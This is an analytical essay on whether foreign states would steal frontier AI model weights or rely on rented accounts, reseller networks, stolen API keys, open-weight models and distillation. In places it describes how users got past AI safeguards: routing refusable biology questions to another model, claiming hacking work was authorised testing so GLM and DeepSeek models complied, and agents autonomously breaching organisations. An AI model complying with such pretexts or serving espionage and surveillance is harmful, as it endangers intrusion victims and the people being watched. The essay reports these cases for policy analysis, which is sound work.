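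Part of the discount comes from free trial credits and from splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because someone bought them with stolen credit cards. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers make their real profit by recording customers' exchanges with Claude, which are useful for training other models. Qian could not verify how widely resellers sell these records, but Anthropic later found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts from data vendors.

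Different businesses supply the accounts, run the servers and find the customers, and hardly any do all three. If Anthropic bans one reseller, that reseller's suppliers and customers are still there, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

These networks are large. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Anthropic's September 2026 report has figures for Chinese AI companies that used fraudulent accounts, mostly to collect training data:

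| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | More than 3 million exchanges in ten days |

These companies' traffic shows how much use the market for rented access can support, although none of them is a hacking unit. On its peak day, Alibaba averaged nearly 35 exchanges a second, whereas GTG-1002 reached several requests a second at its busiest. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the same networks evidently serve several customers. Moonshot used its accounts to answer its own customers, who thought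 they were talking to its Kimi model. If rented access was good enough for an AI company to resell as its own product, it is probably good enough for many hackers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has found state-linked groups using similar methods. UNC5673, a Chinese group that has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, combined accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models into shared pools. Pooling spreads the cost and presumably lets the group carry on if one company closes an account. It also suggests that UNC5673 had little preference among the companies' models. Another Chinese group, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google does not say whether the attempt succeeded. In Google's view, hackers who cycle through accounts and free trials this way are making the AI companies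 subsidise their operations.

The developers of PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program that consults Gemini, prepared for bans. They can send a new access key to copies already running on people's phones. Google has not tied PROMPTSPY to a state, but the design shows how a hacker who expects to lose accounts can keep access to a model. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* quotes Zohaib Ahmed, who read OpenAI's October 2025 report as evidence that banned users move from one provider to another. Ahmed's company, Resemble AI, sells detection software, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

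### Stolen keys

Some hackers avoid paying for access by using stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request, and anyone who has the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic says that a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, free computing, and cover, because the activity appears to the provider to come from the legitimate customer. Brokers buy stolen keys and supply them to reseller networks, which use each key until it runs out and then replace it.

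A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, as well as their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks against others, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, switched to a victim's keys immediately after obtaining them and used them to continue attacking that victim.

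Anthropic does not report a state group running a campaign this way, but a state could buy from the same brokers, and AI keys are plentiful. Companies leave them in public code and mobile apps by mistake. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP planted password-stealing software in LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to several providers' models. Google warned that the incident could expose many AI keys.

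In every case Anthropic investigated, the thieves took the keys from its customers without breaching its own systems. A hacker can steal a key by finding one careless customer among a great many, but stealing the weights requires getting past the developer's defences. Google similarly considers frontier models highly resistant to direct attack, but says the software that connects them to other systems often is not. Stealing a key is therefore an easier way to get a model's help than stealing the model, even for people willing to break into companies.

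### The quality of cheap access

Unofficial services that sell cheap access to commercial models may not supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It tested three popular ones in depth, partly by comparing the patterns in each service's answers with those of known models. Of 24 model connections sold by these services, 11 failed the identity test and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service but about 37 percent through the resellers.

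A failed identity test is strong evidence, but not proof, that a reseller has switched models. Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test in this way. They found that people with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

A hacker who wants a phishing email in good English will hardly notice a weaker model, but one searching router software for an unknown flaw might waste weeks with it. A state can avoid weaker models by running its own pool of accounts, as UNC5673 does, or by paying closer to the official price, which is still trivial for a government. Even at more than a tenth of the official price, good access to released models almost certainly costs much less than a theft, which is all the substitution argument requires.

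### Who pays to run the model

A thief would have to pay for the chips and electricity that a provider supplies to account holders, and Ord gives a reason to think that this bill will grow. Developers can improve a model by using more computation to train it or by letting it use more on each task, for example to reason at length before answering. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times the computation per task improves performance about as much as using five times the computation in training. A model that uses 100 times the computation per task should therefore perform like one trained with about 25 times as much.

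Someone who steals a model that uses a hundred times as much computation per task avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for that computation. Ord considers a future in which training stays at the level of GPT-4 and further progress comes from computation per task. Theft would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls by about three quarters every year. At that rate, the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million in two years. A thief who used the model on a scale similar to its owner's would spend far more than that on running it.

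Account holders also pay for computation, through the price of access. Ord's point therefore shows that a stolen copy is less of a bargain, but not that an account is cheaper. An account is cheaper if the provider can run the model for less than the thief can, or sells access at a loss. Large providers probably can run it for less, and Qian notes that a flat-rate subscription may cost far less than the same usage at the pay-as-you-go rate.

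The argument is weaker for a hacking unit than for a company that wants to serve the public, because a hacking unit needs much less hardware. Ord's scenario also hasn't fully come about, since developers have kept improving models through training as well. They can also use long chains of reasoning to produce training material for the next model, which puts some of the ability gained from the extra computation into weights that a thief can take.

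In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from stolen weights. A state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices if it sold access to the public, because it lacks the chips. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee is not sure they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only months behind. A state that published the model or sold access to it would also reveal the theft and face diplomatic consequences. The developer would probably tighten its security after a theft, so the thief might succeed only once, whereas an account holder can move to the next release.

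### Whether renters want to steal

State hackers' use of commercial models proves only that they want AI assistance. They may still want the weights and use accounts because they have no way to get them.

On this view, hackers who are content with rented access have little reason to steal model weights. This holds even if they want the weights, as long as the weights would add too little to what they already have to justify the theft. Much of their behaviour does suggest that they are content. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, searched for valuable unknown flaws through accounts that Anthropic could close at any moment. UNC5673 dealt with the same risk by gathering more accounts.

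But no one has observed these hackers turning down a copy of the weights. They chose an account over a weaker model or none at all, which suggests they don't want the weights only if an account offers nearly everything the weights would. An account offers no access to unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* names future releases still in testing and specialised models for AI research as attractive targets for China. Banerjee also sees value in stealing such a model if it could speed up AI research enough to help a lagging country overtake its rivals.

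Banerjee's remark about having only one chance also applies here. A state that expected only one chance to steal from an AI company would be foolish to use it on a model that anyone can rent. It would use the released models through accounts and wait. Until the theft, outsiders would see exactly the behaviour that proponents of the substitution argument take as a sign that the state is content with rented access.

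Ample access to one model need not end a user's interest in a better one. As a small example, GTG-50020 already had stolen keys to released models when it sought the unreleased Claude model.

Access to a released model can disappear too. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, a few days after its release, because of new American export controls. People in China were still posting their first impressions of it. Resellers could not have kept selling access once Anthropic had switched the model off. In April 2026, Anthropic had begun asking some customers for an identity document and a live photograph, which Osawa thought might end much of the Chinese use of Claude.

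If accounts do become scarce, the substitution argument implies more demand for stolen weights. Suppose stricter checks cut the value of accounts to the agency in the earlier example from $45 million to $20 million. It could then justify spending $30 million, instead of $5 million, to steal the same model. On this view, a company that drives state hackers off its service would have more reason to guard its weights. The calculation also assumes that the agency treats an account as a slightly worse version of a copy, but an agency that refuses to let an American company read its prompts would not accept an account at any price.

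## The view that rented access makes a stolen copy more valuable

State hackers who rent a model find out how useful it is, come to rely on it, and leave its provider with a detailed record of their work. Any of these could make them want a copy that nobody else controls. For example, an agency may decide, after a year or two of letting an American company read its prompts, that it won't allow this any longer. Economists call two goods complements when having one makes people want the other more, as with printers and ink. If accounts and stolen weights are complements, more rented access means more demand for theft.

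The invented agency described earlier values a stolen copy at $50 million and its accounts at $45 million, so it should spend at most $5 million on a theft. Before its staff had used any AI, it might have valued a copy at $10 million and accounts at $9 million. The accounts provide 90 percent of a copy's value in both cases, but the gain from theft has grown from $1 million to $5 million because the agency has found more uses for the model.

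Now suppose the provider learns enough from the accounts to spoil $15 million worth of the agency's operations. The accounts would then be worth only $30 million, and the agency could justify spending up to $20 million to steal the weights. It could avoid some of that loss by keeping its most sensitive work off the accounts, but it would then have to do that work without the model's help.

### Learning what the model is worth

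The best evidence that agencies are learning what a model is worth comes from surveillance rather than hacking. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit that collects information on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Whoever pays for that office can presumably work out how much the assistant saves in salaries, which nobody could have done before trying it.

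The person who orders the theft of a model is unlikely to be the person who uses it, so what users learn also has to reach whoever would order the theft. There are signs that such knowledge spreads. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance, which colleagues who have never had an account can read.

Some governments that learn the value of a frontier model through rented access have little ability to steal one. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presented this and similar cases in China and Iran as a sign that more powerful models are making it easier for governments to spy on dissidents and journalists. Mali's security services now have good reason to value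 a frontier model, but they are much less likely than China's or Russia's to be able to break into an American AI company and take one.

A state that uses a commercial model also learns mostly about AI in general. A police analyst who saves a week of work with Claude learns that a capable model can save that much time. To learn that Claude itself is worth stealing, the analyst would have to try the same work on a model that anyone can download and get clearly worse results.

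### Relying on a supplier who can leave

The Chinese religious affairs office had also come to depend on its model. One office using the model had replaced teams of analysts, and it could not quickly go back to the old arrangement when Anthropic banned its accounts. The Russian group whose agents kept rebuilding its malware faced the same problem more urgently. A stolen copy would have protected both from a ban.

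Foreign customers also have reason to expect access to become less reliable. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that the risk of theft could make developers wary of placing weights in data centres abroad, since many countries have not begun to think about securing them. Leicht considers distillation the more pressing concern, because it depends on nearly unrestricted access to a model and makes it hard for developers to earn back what they spend. If developers respond by restricting access, a state's hackers lose accounts because its AI companies distilled models. A stolen copy would then be worth more to the state, and an attempt to steal one would give developers another reason to restrict access.

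Still, hackers who depend on a model may not depend on a specific one. Much of what users build around Claude is ordinary text. For example, a United Arab Emirates official who ran a propaganda operation reused a file of standing instructions across hundreds of sessions. Such a file could probably work with another model, as could GTG-1002's framework. A user who fears a ban could test the instructions on a second model in advance, which takes far less effort than breaking into Anthropic.

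### What users give away

Much of what Anthropic published about its suspects, including the students in Changsha, came from their own sessions. For the Russian group GTG-20006, it published an operator's online name, JackPoterz, and the names of the group's malware. Several propaganda and surveillance operations revealed more about the institutions behind them.

| Operation | What its users revealed to Anthropic |
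|---|---|
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies (GTG-34001) | Their locations, institutions and jobs; plans carrying official branding |
| Chinese intelligence work on religious groups (GTG-14020) | One user's job as an information security officer for the state; report templates; the religious leaders it was investigating |
| Chinese police and state security (GTG-14021) | The manual on AI; ten private citizens singled out for "control" |
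| Recruitment of informants among Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Possible recruits and their weaknesses; the messages sent to them |
| The Emirati propaganda operation (GTG-84002) | The senior officials meant to receive its work |

The Iranian users tried to hide their location, because Claude is not available in Iran. They connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told the model where they worked. This kind of slip is hard to prevent. An agency could order its staff to leave out such details, but a model gives better answers when users explain who they are and why they are asking.

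Anthropic makes a similar point about biology. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It expects AI companies to keep learning things about dangerous research that even governments do not know, partly because scientists accidentally reveal secrets. It shared findings from the cases it investigated with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. A state that lets its scientists or spies use Claude therefore has to assume that some of their work will reach the American government.

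A spy who buys cheap access through a reseller network may be even more exposed, because Anthropic, the reseller and any company that buys the transcripts could all read the spy's exchanges with the model.

How much exposure hurts hackers depends on what is revealed. Lawfare observes that hackers who have learned to speed up their development work with AI can return fairly soon after being exposed. That is probably true when the exposure reveals malware and servers, but less so when it reveals people. The operators in Syria can get new accounts and rewrite their messages, but once an American company has a possible informant's name, they cannot make it secret again.

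Hackers who own their tools can also get caught, though it may take much longer. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. The contractor's hackers built their own network-scanning system and relay service. They worked from May 2018 to June 2026 without a supplier who could read each job as they did it. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind both the scanning system and the relay service.

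### The requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed on

A government user who doesn't want an American company to see a task can send it to a Chinese one instead. Lee points out that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal misuse of their models, so attackers who use those models are harder to trace. In 2026, however, two of those companies were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude.

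Anthropic judged that one of the Moonshot customers who unknowingly received answers from Claude was probably connected to the People's Liberation Army. This user uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Some of the cameras stood outside army facilities and institutes of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company. Anthropic received information about a surveillance target and about how the Chinese state watches some of its own sensitive sites.

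DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of certain coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent some of the matching requests to Claude Opus. One came from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry and contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Others came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Their software used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

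These users were almost certainly not told that their requests were going to an American company, and none of them appears to have been hacking. They had chosen a Chinese service, so their cases don't show whether they would have knowingly let Anthropic see their requests. The cases do show that a state can lose control of its secrets even when its staff avoid American models. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own interests were enough to cause this, since both companies also used Claude's answers to train their models.

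A security service that read Anthropic's account would have a strong reason to stop trusting any hosted model, whatever the provider's country. The account is the best evidence for the exposure argument, but it supports demand for models a service can run itself much more clearly than demand for Claude's weights, because the service could switch to a downloaded copy of Kimi or DeepSeek.

However, some of the answers that Moonshot's customers liked may have come from Claude. A police department that moved from the Kimi service to its own copy of Kimi might find the copy worse and, if it learned why, become more interested in Claude. But theft would seem sensible only if the department noticed the difference and cared about it a great deal.

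### From independence to one closed model

Writers on weight theft generally agree that a thief escapes the provider's control, but they less often argue that this control drives states to steal. RAND wrote in 2024 that someone with the weights could readily abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring", but offered this as a reason to protect the weights. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, gave the same reason in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

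Banerjee comes closer to the argument by listing the removal of safeguards among the reasons for stealing a model, which would allow uses such as mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. A state that wants this kind of help and keeps getting refused would have something to gain from the weights. But Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that could speed up AI research, and does not claim that refusals are a stronger motive than the others on the list.

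*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, also presents research as the motive for theft. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, when China is about six months behind. By then the leading models are speeding up AI research, so whoever has the best one can use it to build a better one sooner, and the lead compounds. A national AI project uses the stolen model to try to catch up, and it would want the weights just as much if Chinese hackers had never had Claude accounts.

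CrowdStrike, a security company, offers a similar explanation for the spying it already sees. According to The Washington Times (2026), it linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. It thinks they are after AI capabilities and intellectual property that China cannot develop fast enough on its own. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and intellectual property covers much more than model weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes another response to restricted access, in which users evade the controls and keep their accounts. Its definition of adversarial distillation includes getting around a provider's identity checks and regional blocks to extract a model's abilities.

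The motives that Dean and CrowdStrike describe could lead to theft even without any of the three effects of rented access. The complement argument also requires that hackers' experience with accounts add to the demand for stolen weights. That can happen only if a state has work that is too secret to put through an account and too difficult for any model it can download.

Recruiting informants in Syria is highly secret work, but it required translation, plausible messages and some advice on local military terms, most of which an open-weight model could probably provide. Rebuilding malware is harder, and its secrecy matters less once the malware is on a victim's computer. Searching for unknown flaws in security products fits this view best because both secrecy and a strong model matter, but GTG-10007 did that work through Claude accounts.

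Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models limits the value of a theft. Nevo replied that it does matter if countries are competing for the most capable model, but much less if someone wants to do one terrible thing and the stolen model can already do it. The same reasoning applies to secret work. An agency with a stolen model that can find flaws in routers does not lose that ability when Anthropic releases a better one. But the agency also doesn't need the newest model, and if it can wait some months, an open-weight model may become capable enough.

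A case from biology suggests how users respond when a provider monitors them and refuses some requests. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions, and one funding application proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform hid the scientists' work by sending requests through a service that did not retain their contents. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to another company's model, and the developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

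These scientists valued American frontier models enough to get them covertly, as the complement argument would predict. They also wanted privacy and fewer refusals, but the platform partly solved both problems while still renting access. A state could get tired of such workarounds, especially if every good model refused the same request. As long as some companies' models are more permissive than others, though, users can switch to one of those, which is easier than stealing weights.

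A state that does turn to theft may also want algorithmic insights, the subject of a later RAND study. These methods let developers get more out of the same computing power, and between 2012 and 2023 they halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state that stole them could improve its own models for years. A government whose main worry is dependence on American companies may value them more than one model that its developer will soon replace.

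### Why exposed users come back

Many hackers keep using rented models after they are exposed, which would be surprising if exposure hurt them so much. Anthropic shut down the biology platform's accounts in May 2026 and told other AI companies and the authorities what it had found, but the operator had access again within days. APT28, the Russian military group whose questions about satellites and radar Microsoft disclosed in 2024, later used malware that sent its requests to a model on another company's servers. These users appear to find being watched acceptable.

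They may instead have chosen what they could safely reveal. A Russian operative who used Claude for propaganda in the Central African Republic did most of the planning before sending any prompts. The people recruiting in Syria used separate systems to gather messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then used Claude to analyse the results. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. If this is common, the same agencies may have more sensitive work that they would only give to a model running on their own computers. Their continued use of Claude would then reveal little about how much they wanted a private copy.

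That reply works for the toxin researcher, but not for the operation in Syria. After collecting the messages elsewhere, its operator had Claude draft approaches to possible informants and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator also looked for people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, because Chinese security services could use those relatives as leverage. An intelligence service would have especially strong reason to hide this kind of work from a foreign company.

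One possible explanation is that the operator was a contractor, as Anthropic suspects with low confidence. A contractor gets paid for producing results quickly, while the agency bears most of the damage if the sources become known. The agency might badly want independence and not know that its contractor was using Claude. Now that Anthropic has published the case, the agency could forbid its contractors to use foreign models, and Anthropic would see only that some accounts had stopped being used.

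## The view that open-weight models and distillation meet the demand

An agency that forbids its contractors to use Claude or ChatGPT has to give them an alternative. It can download an open-weight model from Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot for free and run it privately, so it doesn't have to rely on an outside provider or steal weights.

After tighter checks on its accounts, the invented agency from earlier could justify spending up to $30 million to steal weights worth $50 million to it. But suppose it can also download a model worth $42 million to it after running costs. It would switch to that model, and stealing the weights would then gain it only $8 million, however much less useful its accounts became.

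On this view, bans and exposure push hackers to download open-weight models rather than steal the weights of closed ones. This holds only if open-weight models are good enough for the work and stay close to the best closed models as those improve. Distillation helps them keep up by copying abilities from closed models into models that anyone can download.

### Why Chinese hackers use DeepSeek

In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, says TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that showed government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits, and another,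 Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

TeamT5's researchers think these hackers like DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little to run, has weak safeguards against hacking and is easy to customise. They had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. A stolen copy of a leading American model would probably be expensive to run too. Groups that avoid the best free model because of its running costs are unlikely to want a stolen one for everyday work, although a ministry with its own data centre might.

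The doubling is weak evidence because TeamT5 gave no baseline for it, and the groups may have been hiring people or receiving longer target lists over the same period. The researchers also couldn't always tell which model a group had used. DeepSeek, China's embassy in Washington and China's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

Some Chinese hackers also kept using American models. The group Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a startup of about ten people had consulted ChatGPT while building a program to decrypt a victim's stolen Signal messages. The startup sold hacking tools to at least four groups. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to get past their safeguards. So some hackers would prefer a better model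 than DeepSeek, but only if using it doesn't take too much effort.

### How well the attacks work

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got an unusually close look at a hacker's use of DeepSeek because an agent running on the model exposed the hacker's keys, target lists and session logs on the open internet. The Chinese-speaking hacker was directing the agent by text message, and it started a file server in the wrong folder.

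In one session in May 2026, the agent found 84 installations of a program for building AI applications and tried a published exploit on them. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided the product was not worth more effort, compared ten product families and chose a widely used automation program with more than 25,000 exposed installations in China. It probed about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but their settings also blocked the exploit. The agent did not fully compromise any target. Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

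Unit 42 thought the agent had come close to succeeding, since the attack would have worked on targets with weaker settings. But the case is weak evidence about state hackers. The hacker appears to be a lone opportunist in Zhuhai, and Unit 42 does not tie this person to a government. The hacker also used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have read every request. Public weights make a hacker independent of the developer only if the model runs somewhere other than the developer's servers.

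A later campaign did much better. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes hackers who used Cairn, a free framework for automated security testing. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, explains that in each cycle the model reviews what it has confirmed, chooses one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model reaches its goal or runs out of options, or until the operator stops it. The operator often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal.

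In August and September 2026 the hackers ran 25 operations of this kind against at least 19 organisations, and broke into or took data from ten of them. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked on defence, and four worked on human rights or other civil-society causes. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the operations were intelligence collection linked to China, and thinks one operator or a small team ran them all. Thirteen operations used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and twelve used two versions of DeepSeek V4. The hackers told the models that the work was authorised testing, and neither company's models refused.

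At an American teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. At a semiconductor company, the hackers created new administrator accounts. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reports that the tools let the hackers attack on a much larger scale than people achieve by typing commands themselves. The hackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and published flaws that nobody had fixed, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. People had done some of the groundwork. For one target, a supplier of chip-making equipment, the agent received shared passwords that somebody must have collected beforehand.

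This is the best evidence that a probable state operation can get useful results without American models. It is weaker evidence that such an operation can do so without an outside provider, because Zorz does not say whether the hackers ran GLM and DeepSeek themselves or paid someone else to.

An intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026 was at least as ambitious, but it isn't evidence for or against this view. Lee reports that the Israeli company Dream called it the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had carried out an intrusion but did not name a culprit. The hackers built their tool from two free frameworks, but Dream could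 not determine which model it used. It may have been DeepSeek on a private server or Claude accessed with a stolen key.

### Police units with their own models

The clearest description of a Chinese state body running models on its own machines concerns propaganda and harassment, not hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. The reports mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly open-weight models, most of them Chinese, that the teams ran locally. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and officials have reason to exaggerate to their superiors how modern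 their methods are.

In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI found posts online that matched it. The refusal did not stop the operation or delay it for long. Perhaps the staff or a local model wrote the plan. Either option would have been far easier than obtaining a copy of GPT without its refusals.

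It is odd that someone in a service with its own private models gave secret reports to an American company. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had found two more Chinese influence operations using ChatGPT and could not determine why they had chosen it over local Chinese models. The operators of one probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, so the police strategy may not have applied to them. Both operations wanted images as well as comments in natural English, and neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Qwen2.5 can generate images.

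Whatever the reason, local models had not replaced ChatGPT for these users. This counts against the claim that open-weight models satisfy everyone, but it doesn't suggest demand for stolen weights, because people who send their work reports to OpenAI evidently don't feel much need for a private copy of its model.

### How distillation copies abilities

A company that wants to distil Claude sends it a great many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own student model to reproduce them. The student reads a prompt and predicts Claude's answer one token at a time. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make Claude's actual token slightly more probable. After enough examples, the student handles similar problems much as Claude does.

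The most valuable answers include the reasoning the teacher writes out before it replies. A student trained on that reasoning learns the method directly instead of having to infer it from final answers. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning to make saved transcripts less useful, and it found that several Chinese companies had developed ways to recover the full version.

Distillation produces a different model rather than a copy of the teacher. The student keeps its own architecture and size, and it learns only from the answers its developers collected. The teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step, but an account holder generally sees only the token selected, so much of what the teacher has learned never reaches the student.

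Still, Anthropic found in experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in hacking or biology even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. A hacking unit would count the loss of the teacher's safeguards as an advantage, though it is a defect for an AI company that wants a safe product.

### The campaigns against American models

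Since February 2026 Anthropic has found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. That is about 1.6 million exchanges a day for Alibaba, 250,000 for Moonshot and 860,000 for DeepSeek. Not every exchange became training material. Moonshot's total probably includes requests that it passed to Claude to serve its own customers, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research. But these companies collected more than enough exchanges to improve their models, since Anthropic got large improvements in its own experiments with fewer.

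Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models. MiniMax, another of the seven, used a shell company with no obvious connection to it to set up a service that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and offers no Chinese ones. It apparently did this to record customers' exchanges as training material.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. They said it was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and that campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok went back to at least late 2024. They also said DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from other companies' models.

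The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. If they are right, the Chinese government knew that its companies were using fraudulent accounts to acquire American models' abilities and let them continue. It would then have less reason to order a risky break-in for the same abilities.

Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but its list of the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out months later. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which might explain some of the list, but GPT-5 also came out after the mid-2025 end date that the agencies give. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable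 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so if this is correct, some of a new closed model's abilities reached a free one within weeks.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, is the clearest link between distillation and hacking. The agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and also used Claude Opus. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers at Graphistry, a software company that tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to Axios. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, the hackers in the Cairn campaign were using it against American organisations. If the model was distilled as suspected, a probable Chinese espionage operation had some of the abilities of two closed American models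 without anyone having stolen their weights.

Zhipu then targeted hacking skill directly. Anthropic found that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public collections of software flaws into practice challenges and gathered solutions to them from another American company's AI, after safeguards on Fable had frustrated its first attempt. A Chinese hacking unit that waited for GLM 5.3 would benefit from this work without having asked for it.

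### How far behind the free models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model then. Axios reported that tests by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, the second of which makes tools for finding flaws in code, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws.

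CAISI tested one model at one moment, so its assessment doesn't show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. GLM-5.2 matched two American models that the public could use, and it was presumably further behind a restricted model such as Mythos. Hackers may also be using models weaker than the best free one, because many choose DeepSeek over stronger Chinese models to save money.

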